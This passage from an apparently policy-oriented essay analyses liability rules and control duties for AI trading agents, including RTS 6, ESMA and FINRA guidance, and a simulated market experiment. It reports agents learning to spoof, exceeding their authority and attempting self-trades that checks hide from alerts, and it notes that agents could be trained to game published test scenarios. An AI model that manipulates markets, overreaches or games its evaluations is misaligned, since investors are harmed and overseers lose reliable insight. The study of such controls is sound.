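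A court can partly meet this objection by considering the risk of a chain reaction when it decides how much care is reasonable. If an accident in the table's market would cost $50 million after spreading to other exchanges, the expected total cost is $2.2 million with tests alone and $1.5 million with the second team as well, so a careful firm should hire the second team. Some accidents will still happen, but whether the firm should pay for them is a separate question from whether it behaved badly.

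Yadav objects to strict liability because trading firms cannot predict some of the losses they would have to pay for. A toy manufacturer may know from experience that 5% of its products are defective, so it can set money aside for claims. A trading firm has no such figure for crashes that depend on how other firms' programs react, so it cannot estimate how much to set aside. Extra care will not prevent every error either.

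A defender of strict liability can reply that a firm can reduce its risk without predicting a particular accident. It can run fewer agents, trade smaller amounts or stay out of markets it understands poorly. Shavell saw this as the rule's advantage. The firm also knows more about its own program than the investors who would otherwise bear the loss. But the firm needs some idea of the overall risk to decide how much to cut back, and a new agent may have no record of rare disasters from which to estimate it.

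The reply does not solve Yadav's other problem with strict liability, which is that a firm facing ruin either way may "go for broke". Suppose a firm has $5 million and its agent could cause a crash costing others $100 million. A simple strategy earns $1 million with a 2% chance of a crash, and a riskier one earns $2 million with a 6% chance. If the firm could pay in full, it would use neither, because the expected harm of $2 million from the simple strategy and $6 million from the risky one exceeds what each earns. But the firm can lose only $5 million, so it expects to make $900,000 from the simple strategy and $1.7 million from the risky one.

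Yadav would make exchanges pay for harm that traders cannot afford to cover. Exchanges see the orders first, know their members' history and can halt trading. They would be strictly liable and would contribute to a shared fund, which would compensate people harmed by disruptions and then try to recover the money from the traders responsible. This is a little surprising after Yadav's criticism of strict liability, but the reasoning is consistent, because an exchange can watch the whole market and stop a crash from spreading, while a single trader cannot.

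Yadav acknowledges that the plan would raise trading fees and, in a shorter version of the article, that traders might take more risks if exchanges are ready to pay. Exchanges also earn money from the traders they would have to discipline. Yadav was writing about preset algorithms, and exchanges would find it even harder to anticipate what an agent that keeps learning will do.

### Putting a number on market harm

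A harm-based rule requires a figure for the harm, and even a simple case can produce several. Suppose an agent's false orders push a share price down by 50 cents for five minutes, and investors sell two million shares at the lower price. The sellers lose $1 million and the buyers gain $1 million. If the buyer was the firm using the agent, it has in effect taken the money from the sellers, but if the buyers were unconnected investors, the losses and gains cancel out.

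A regulator that counted only net losses would then set the fine at zero, although thousands of people had sold at a false price. If it counted all losses, it would set the fine at $1 million, even if society had lost much less. Neither figure includes the harm of misleading people who used the price without trading, or of making investors more reluctant to trade in future.

The regulator also needs to know what the price would have been without the agent's orders. After a sudden drop and recovery, the price a few minutes before the drop is a reasonable guide. It is a poor guide if real news arrived at the same moment, or if the agent distorted the price slightly over several months.

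Other traders' programs make it harder to identify what caused the harm. They may react to a false price by selling too, which spreads the damage, or they may stop trading, which leaves fewer buyers. Yadav notes that regulators would struggle to say which response was wrong. The crash of May 6, 2010 shows how uncertain the cause can remain after years of investigation. The SEC and CFTC first pointed to a mutual fund's sale of 75,000 futures contracts. In 2015, US authorities pointed to Sarao, whose false orders allegedly made up about 29% of the sell orders in the main futures market that day. Nobody can say with confidence what share of the harm the fund or Sarao should pay for.

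Regulators can estimate losses in narrower cases. AXA Rosenberg and Two Sigma could repay their clients because each firm had managed identifiable funds, and investigators could compare the funds' results with what a correct or unaltered model would have done. NYSE's members could claim for particular trades after the failed auctions. Harm-based payments therefore work better for errors that affect a known group than for a brief distortion of the whole market. Where loss estimates are unreliable, a regulator might do better to use a fixed scale based on the size and duration of the disruption. That would be easier to apply, but it would not measure the harm in each case.

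### Luck and near misses

Suppose two firms release the same untested agent on the same day, and each agent sends a burst of mistaken orders. The first firm's orders reach a busy market and hardly move the price. The second firm's orders arrive when few people are trading and cost investors $10 million. A fine equal to the harm would be nothing for the first firm and $10 million for the second, although both made the same mistake.

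An economist would answer that the unequal results don't weaken deterrence, because neither firm knew in advance whether it would be lucky, so both had the same reason to test the agent. Over many years of trading, a firm's good and bad luck may also roughly balance out, but a small firm may close after one disastrous accident, before that can happen. This argument also addresses only incentives, not the feeling that equally careless people deserve equal treatment.

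Near misses raise the same issue. Citigroup nearly sold far more shares by mistake than it did, but a fine based purely on harm would not have counted the sales that never happened. In theory this is acceptable. If a firm has a 1% chance of causing $1 billion of harm and will pay for all of it if it happens, its expected cost is $10 million, the same as the expected harm.

The theory fails if the firm has only $50 million. Its expected cost is then $500,000, one-twentieth of the expected harm, and it may pay nothing if it closes before the accident. The regulator therefore has to act on the near miss, or on the weak controls that made it possible, which is the argument for preventive duties. Regulators can also learn from near misses without imposing fines, provided that firms report them. Fining every reported near miss could discourage reporting.

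### Driving out useful traders

Strict liability leads a firm to trade the right amount only if its profits reflect all the benefits of its trading, but trading often benefits other people too. A market maker who offers better prices saves money for everyone who buys or sells. Yadav cites a study of one exchange where the spread, the gap between buying and selling prices, fell by almost half after a large high-speed trader arrived.

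Suppose a market maker's agent earns the firm $800,000 a year, saves investors $3 million and causes $1 million of expected harm. Society is $2.8 million better off with the agent, but under strict liability the firm would lose $200,000 a year and shut the agent down. Under negligence, the firm would keep the agent running if it took reasonable care. This is probably the best argument for applying negligence to ordinary market making, at least where firms can afford to pay for the harm they carelessly cause.

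The firm could try to recover the $200,000 by charging investors slightly more. If they value its service at $3 million, it should be able to keep trading and still leave them better off. But competition may prevent it from raising its prices if regulators fail to notice similar harm by rival firms, which could then charge less. By contrast, two firms racing to reach the same price a millisecond sooner may spend a great deal without helping investors much, and the market would lose little if liability drove one of them out.

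Liability for harm could do the most damage during a crisis. High-speed traders can leave a market almost at once, and official reports found that many stopped or reduced their trading during the crash of May 2010 and the sudden swing in US Treasury prices in October 2014. A firm that might have to pay for any harm its agent does in a panic has even more reason to switch the agent off. This makes it harder for everyone else to trade, but the firm may owe nothing for leaving.

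### Accidents and wrongs

The economic theory implies that an accident and a fraud should bring the same fine if they cause the same harm and are equally easy to detect. Many people would reject that conclusion. A defender of the intent test would say that the fraudster used other traders' trust to take their money, whereas the careless firm only failed to protect them. A legal finding of fraud also publicly establishes that someone wronged the victims, while a fine based on harm only charges the firm for the damage.

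Judging AI trading by its harm is also arguably unfair, because people can choose not to commit an intentional offence but can't guarantee, even in good faith, that they will never have an accident. This matters most when the sanction is prison. It might be fair to make a person who took every sensible precaution pay for an agent's mistake, as a business pays for other costs, but imprisoning them would treat bad luck as a crime.

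Economists can partly explain why people usually want fraud punished more heavily than software errors. A planned manipulation is likely to cause harm every time it succeeds, while a bug may do so only occasionally. Fraudsters also try to avoid detection, which raises the fine under the formula, and they may be more likely to repeat the conduct. But investigators who could measure the likely harm, the chance of detection and the risk of repetition directly would not need intent as a clue to them.

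The explanation is incomplete. In a variation on the manipulation case, a trader openly deceives other people, is certain to be caught and repays every dollar the victims lose. On a purely economic view, repayment settles the matter, but most people would probably still think the trader had done something wrong that repayment did not undo. The theory also usually counts an offender's gain as a benefit to society, to be weighed against the harm. That makes sense for a factory that pollutes while making something useful, but it is odd to credit a spoofer with money taken from other traders.

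These arguments support requiring intent for the most strongly condemned offences, but they don't show that a firm should pay nothing when intent is absent. A court could use harm to decide how much a firm owes and intent to decide whether anyone committed fraud. If an agent learned to deceive on its own, the firm would compensate the victims, but nobody would go to prison because no person had planned the deception.

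The compromise has a drawback when the evidence is incomplete. A manager who secretly wanted a manipulative agent might look the same as one who trained it badly, and the firm might treat compensation as an ordinary business expense. Multiplying the payment to reflect the chance of detection would remove the expected profit, but the manager would still avoid the condemnation.

### Which disagreements evidence could settle

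Several of these disputes are empirical. Regulators could estimate how often they detect manipulation by secretly adding known examples to the data their surveillance staff review, although the estimate would not cover schemes that nobody had thought to include. Researchers could compare spreads and trading volumes before and after an exchange made firms pay for disruptions. Insurers' claims records might eventually show whether accidents involving AI agents are predictable enough to insure. If they showed a stable accident rate, Yadav's objection that firms cannot plan for strict liability would be much weaker.

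Better data would not settle whether to count a seller's loss when a buyer gains the same amount. An economist interested in total wealth may ignore the transfer, but for Fletcher, who is concerned with integrity, an unjust transfer is a harm in itself. Data also cannot establish whether a manipulator's profit deserves any weight, or whether two equally careless firms should pay the same when only one had the bad luck to cause harm.

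The hardest question about values may be who should bear the losses when everyone has taken reasonable care. A negligence rule leaves them with the investors who happened to be trading, while strict liability moves them to the firm that chose to run the agent and expected to profit from it. Many people will find strict liability fairer even if both rules produce the same number of accidents, but others will object to making a firm pay when it did nothing wrong.

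## Duties to control AI agents before harm occurs

Regulators can ask whether a firm has adequate safeguards for its AI agent, even before anything goes wrong, without asking what the agent intended or how much damage it did. Europe and the United States both impose duties of this kind on firms, although most of them predate AI agents and the most ambitious American proposal never took effect.

### From the first test to the kill switch

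*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6 (regulatory technical standards 6), sets out the EU's most detailed rules on trading software. It covers investment firms that use algorithmic trading, regardless of the underlying technology.

Before using an algorithm, a firm must test it away from its live systems. Its testing methods must ensure that the algorithm "does not behave in an unintended manner", does not contribute to disorderly trading and keeps working in stressed markets. Someone chosen by senior management must then approve the launch. The firm must also limit what the algorithm can trade, the price, value and number of its orders, the positions it can build and the number of exchanges it can use. The preamble recommends cautious limits and closer monitoring at first, even for an algorithm that has worked well on another exchange.

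Once trading starts, automatic checks must block orders with unusual prices, values or sizes, and limit how many messages the firm sends. The firm must also count how often a strategy has run and, after a set number of repetitions, disable the system until a designated employee turns it back on. This control might have stopped Knight's router within seconds.

RTS 6 also requires the firm to have "kill functionality", the ability to cancel any or all of its unfilled orders immediately on every exchange. To cancel only some orders, the firm has to know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each one. Canceling orders does not reverse completed trades. If an agent buys $3 billion of shares by mistake, the firm still holds them, so RTS 6 separately requires a plan for managing open positions and for shutting the system down without disrupting the market.

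The European Commission also requires automated surveillance for the signs of manipulation in Article 12 of the Market Abuse Regulation. Alerts must normally be ready by the start of the next trading day. That may be soon enough to catch a manipulator, but an agent trading all day could repeat the same pattern thousands of times before anyone sees the first alert.

Once a year, the risk management staff assess the firm's algorithms, governance and emergency plans and write a report. Internal auditors check the report, senior management approves it, and the firm must fix any weaknesses found. The review includes stress tests at twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months. These tests show whether a system can handle the traffic, but not whether an AI agent would change its strategy during a market panic.

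### ESMA's briefing on AI

RTS 6 does not mention AI, so ESMA sent supervisors a briefing in February 2026 that explained how to apply it to AI. ESMA calls the briefing a "nonbinding convergence tool". According to Linklaters' *MiFID II*, it draws on supervisors' 2024 review of firms' order checks, which followed a flash crash in Nordic shares in 2022.

Several of ESMA's recommendations extend duties that firms already have. ESMA recommends that a firm cover its use of AI in its annual assessment. RTS 6 requires compliance staff to have a general understanding of the firm's algorithms, and ESMA adds that the firm should be able to explain how AI affects the algorithms' decisions. It is unclear how detailed the explanation must be. A firm can easily say that its agent trades on news and recent prices, but it may have no reliable way to explain why the agent sold a particular share at 10:42.

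Firms must test again after a material change, which ESMA defines as one that "may alter the behaviour, risk profile, or compliance posture" of the system. Linklaters points out that firms are also expected to watch for small changes that gradually add up to a material one. This matters for an agent that keeps learning, because its behavior can change without anyone editing the code.

According to Macfarlanes, ESMA advises firms to check orders with both hard blocks and soft blocks that only alert the trader, and to write the hard limits into the algorithm itself where possible. When choosing the limits, firms should consider the full range of signals that could lead the system to trade, including those from generative AI or other systems whose output is not fully predictable.

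According to the briefing, a firm that trades with somebody else's algorithm remains fully responsible for meeting the requirements. If the supplier is outside the EU and has no EU authorization, the European firm is solely responsible, so it needs a contract that gives it enough access to test the algorithm. The EU's AI Act adds little for now because it does not class AI used in trading as "high risk", though that classification is subject to annual review.

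### FINRA's advice on agents

In the United States, FINRA's Rule 3110 requires a brokerage firm to have a reasonably designed supervisory system tailored to its business. The rule applies to any technology, but FINRA had said little about AI agents until recently. Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) notes that the edition of FINRA's report published on December 9, 2025 was the first to discuss the risks of AI agents.

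FINRA's *GenAI* chapter in that edition warns that agents may exceed the authority their users meant to give them, and that it can be hard to trace how they reached a result after many steps. It adds that a poorly designed reward could lead an agent to make decisions that hurt investors or markets, much as the profit reward did in Byrd's spoofing simulation. The chapter says firms "may wish to consider" how to track and limit an agent's actions and where a person should review its work.

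This is very mildly worded advice, but DLA Piper (2025) takes the report to mean that a firm should have at least some human oversight or adapted quality testing if it wants to show that its written procedures are reasonable. Ignoring the advice doesn't in itself break a rule, but it would make the firm's supervision harder to defend after an accident.

The following month, FINRA published a list of the kinds of agent that firms were starting to explore. The list, in Ruppert's *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, includes "trade execution agents", which analyze the market, develop strategies and carry out trades with varying levels of human oversight. The post says that it creates no new requirements.

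FINRA's 2027 report is more specific. According to Almazora, it suggests narrow access to the firm's systems, detailed activity logs and clear authority to shut an agent down. It also suggests keeping agents out of trading, payment and account-modification systems, which presumably suits agents that do research or paperwork rather than trade. A quarter of FINRA's member firms have reported using generative AI tools, twice the share of a year earlier, but that figure does not show how many let an agent place orders.

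### The rule the CFTC gave up

The Market Access Rule does not cover ordinary futures, and the CFTC once tried to write much more detailed rules for the firms that trade them. The agency proposed Regulation Automated Trading (Regulation AT) in December 2015 and revised the proposal in November 2016. Morgan Lewis' *Farewell Reg AT, Hello Electronic Trading Principles* (2020) explains that firms using algorithms to trade for themselves would have had to register with the agency and put risk controls on their orders. Davis Polk's *CFTC Withdraws Reg AT Proposal* says that other businesses involved in a trade would also have had to run checks at different points.

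The CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020) records the trading industry's complaints that the proposed rules were too prescriptive, would duplicate existing controls and would cost more than they were worth. The industry also objected to letting the agency obtain source code without a subpoena. A trading firm's code may be its most valuable secret, and a subpoena gives the firm a chance to object before it hands anything over. But the cancellation rules in Coscia's programs were some of the most revealing evidence against him, and quick access to code could help investigators explain a crash while the explanation is still useful. Eventus' *CFTC Withdraws Reg AT and Approves Electronic Trading Proposal* reports that the CFTC dropped the whole proposal, including the access to code, in June 2020.

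The same dispute would look different for an AI agent, because the source code of a learned system mostly shows how to train and run it. The strategy is in millions or billions of numerical settings that nobody can read like a program. An investigator would learn more from a working copy of the agent, its training records and a log of its orders. A firm that rents a language model from a supplier might be unable to provide the copy or the training records, because it never had them.

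The CFTC's *Electronic Trading Risk Principles* (2021) replaced Regulation AT with three principles that apply to futures exchanges instead of trading firms. An exchange must have rules for its traders that prevent, detect and limit disruptions. It must run its own checks on every electronic order before the order can trade, and it must promptly tell the CFTC about any significant disruption. Exchanges can comply by adopting rules and controls "reasonably designed" for these purposes, the same flexible standard that the SEC and FINRA use.

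A statement published with the CFTC (2020) withdrawal notice in July objected that the proposed principles were not a new approach, since an existing regulation already required exchanges, in general terms, to control the risk of disruptions. It called inaction "a luxury that we can ill-afford". In December, *Statement of Chairman Heath P. Tarbert in Support of the Final Rule* (Tarbert, 2020) defended the final version by arguing that "What is sound regulation today may not be sound regulation tomorrow."

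The CFTC's flexible principles probably work better today than a detailed rule from 2016 would, because they don't have to be rewritten for language models. But they impose no testing duty directly on a firm that trains an agent to trade futures for the firm's own account. Any such duty would have to come mainly from the exchange, which sees the agent's orders but not how the firm trained or tested it.

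### Two language models behind the same checks

Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *TradeGauntlet*, tested how order checks affect AI agents with legitimate jobs. They ran two Anthropic language models in a simulated market, Claude Haiku 5.5 for 1,440 sessions and Claude Sonnet 5.5 for 240. Each session lasted 12 minutes. Every minute, the model received the current orders and its own recent trades and decided what to do next.

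In one task, the model had to buy 40 lots (units of the simulated security) cheaply. In the other, it had to act as a market maker without holding or owing more than 30 lots. In some sessions, the instructions included a one-sentence reminder about proper conduct.

The researchers also varied the checks on orders. The basic set rejected orders that were too large, orders at too many different prices, and orders that would trade against the agent's own. A stricter set also capped the total size of the agent's waiting orders on each side, because a check on single orders would stop one order for 60 lots but allow six orders for 10 lots each. Separately, surveillance software checked for self-trades and for three patterns that resemble spoofing.

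Neither model set off an alert while buying. In market making, all the alerts were for self-trades. A self-trade can happen when an agent has an open order to buy at $100.02, the market falls, and the agent offers to sell at $100.01 without canceling the first order. The exchange matches the two orders, and other traders see a sale even though ownership hasn't changed. FINRA generally accepts accidental self-trades as genuine, but it requires firms to have procedures to prevent a pattern of them. A firm could therefore breach that duty even if neither its staff nor its agent meant to inflate the trading volume.

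The table shows the market-making results with no checks and with the stricter set. Two-sided fills are the smaller of the amounts bought and sold, so an agent that buys 20 lots and sells 18 has two-sided fills of 18 lots.

| Model and instructions | Sessions with an alert, no checks | Sessions with an alert, strict checks | Average two-sided fills, no checks | Average two-sided fills, strict checks |
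|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet, task only | 10 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 22.9 | 18.1 |
| Sonnet, with reminder | 2 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 20.4 | 18.7 |
| Haiku, task only | 2 of 120 | 0 of 120 | 13.3 | 14.0 |
| Haiku, with reminder | 1 of 120 | 0 of 120 | 10.9 | 10.5 |

The checks rejected every order that would have caused a self-trade, so the alerts necessarily disappeared. Sonnet still tried to place 16 such orders. An examiner who saw only the alerts could not tell an agent that avoids self-trades from one that keeps attempting them. Nandi and colleagues therefore recommend recording what the agent attempted and why the checks accepted or rejected it, as well as the trades and alerts.

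The strict checks also cut Sonnet's two-sided fills by about 15%. Of its 89 rejected orders, 63 broke the limit on the number of different prices, which is unrelated to self-trades. A firm that wanted only to stop self-trades might have kept most of those fills by using a single check. But the price limit exists to prevent false orders at several levels. Neither model placed such orders in 1,680 sessions, so whether the limit is worth the lost fills depends on how likely the agent is to place them.

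The reminder reduced Sonnet's alerts with no clear effect on its fills. Haiku rarely traded with itself even without the reminder, which reduced its fills by 2.8 lots per session and had no detectable benefit. A written instruction is the cheapest safeguard a firm can add, but these results suggest that the firm has to test it separately on each model.

The experiment was limited to a market with one security and no other traders who planned their responses, and it tested only one wording of the reminder. The models also did not learn from one session to the next. Byrd's trader learned to spoof by practicing until it made a profit, so the absence of spoofing alerts here is weak evidence about agents that train on their own profits.

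### Reasonable controls for a system that changes

The "reasonably designed" standard is already hard to apply to a router that does the same thing every day. It is harder to apply to an AI agent, which may behave differently after more training, after its supplier updates the underlying model, or because the market has changed. A firm could test an agent thoroughly in January and be running something quite different in June. The regulator then has to decide whether the January tests were still reasonable, usually after an accident, when the missing test looks obvious.

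Some safeguards don't depend on predicting the agent. A $5 million cap on waiting orders works the same whether the agent is following last year's strategy or one it learned this morning. The cap has to suit the market, since $5 million may be trivial in Apple's shares but enormous in a small company's. RTS 6 requires firms to adjust their risk limits for such differences. But caps are much better at stopping a runaway program than a subtle manipulator, because a few misleading orders in a thinly traded stock might stay well below any sensible limit.

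A firm can decide in advance how much an agent's behavior may change before the firm tests it again. Suppose an agent cancels 60% of its large orders when it passes its tests, and the figure rises by one percentage point a week. A firm that compares each week only with the one before will notice nothing alarming, but after 25 weeks the agent will be canceling 85%. If the firm instead compares the agent with the last version it fully tested, and repeats the tests whenever the figure has moved by five points, it will test again in week five. It would need to do this with several measures, because an agent's behavior could change without affecting its cancellation rate. Firms can make these comparisons if they record which version of a model they used and when, as FINRA suggests.

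This does not remove the uncertainty, because someone still has to justify the five points. Regulators could help by publishing standard market scenarios that every trading agent must pass. Firms would then know what to expect, but they might train their agents to do well only in those scenarios. Regulators would therefore have to keep some scenarios secret and regularly replace the published ones.

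### Controls that exist on paper

A control-based duty can also become a paperwork exercise. Knight's chief executive signed a certificate about the firm's controls less than five months before the firm lost $460 million. An annual assessment of an AI agent could run to hundreds of pages and still omit the fault that later causes harm. Large firms can afford to produce such documents, which may do more to protect them from regulators than to prevent accidents. A small firm with a simple, well-controlled agent struggles with the cost.

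Firms can fake human oversight particularly easily, even unintentionally. If an agent asks for approval 2,000 times in a trading day of six and a half hours, its supervisor has under 12 seconds for each request. The firm could still truthfully report that a person approved every trade. Citigroup's trader faced a similar problem, because a warning appeared in a pop-up with 711 messages.

Examiners can deal with some of this by testing the controls instead of reading about them. They can ask a firm to use its kill switch in a simulated market and time how long it takes to cancel the orders. They can also add a few obviously bad trades to the supervisor's queue and see how many get through. Firms can run these tests themselves, and FINRA has suggested that people who did not develop the software should test it. The tests cost money, and an examiner can run only a few of them, but a firm will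 find them harder to pass with only a well-written policy.

Even routine records have some value. A firm that must test its agent for misleading orders gains little by choosing not to look, because failing to test is itself a breach. This is an advantage over offences that require intent. The duty works only if regulators enforce it before an accident, which is less certain given the SEC's current preference for cases involving harm.

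### Agents that customers bring

Most of these duties fall on firms, not on retail investors who connect AI agents to their brokerage accounts. RTS 6 does not require these investors to test their agents, and FINRA has no authority over the investors or, usually, the developers. Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents* quotes House Democrats' concern about "the accountability of AI developers", who could sell an agent to thousands of people without owing any of these duties.

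The broker still has to check the orders it sends to an exchange, whether a person or an AI agent chose them. The checks in *TradeGauntlet* would work on a customer's agent as well as a firm's own, and a broker could apply them to every account. In the EU, a firm that gives clients direct electronic access to an exchange is responsible for their compliance with the algorithmic trading rules, and under RTS 6's preamble it should know enough about their intentions, abilities and finances. But an ordinary retail account may not count as direct access, and a broker can hardly investigate the intentions of a million customers.

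Checks on individual accounts also miss what many accounts do together. If 10,000 customers use the same agent and it decides to buy each of them 50 shares of the same small company, the orders total 500,000 shares. No single order looks unusual, and if the customers are spread across ten brokers, each broker sees only a fraction of the total.

One remedy would be to label each order with the agent responsible for it. RTS 6 already requires firms to know which algorithm is responsible for each of their own orders, but brokers would have to collect this information from customers and pass it to exchanges or regulators, who could then add up one agent's orders across the market. The label would work better against accidents than against fraud, because someone who wanted to hide an agent could leave it off.

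Lawmakers could also require developers to test any agent they market for trading. Deciding which developers the duty should cover is difficult. A company that advertises a trading agent is an easy case, but a customer can also give a general-purpose model access to a brokerage account, and the model's developer may not know that it is trading.
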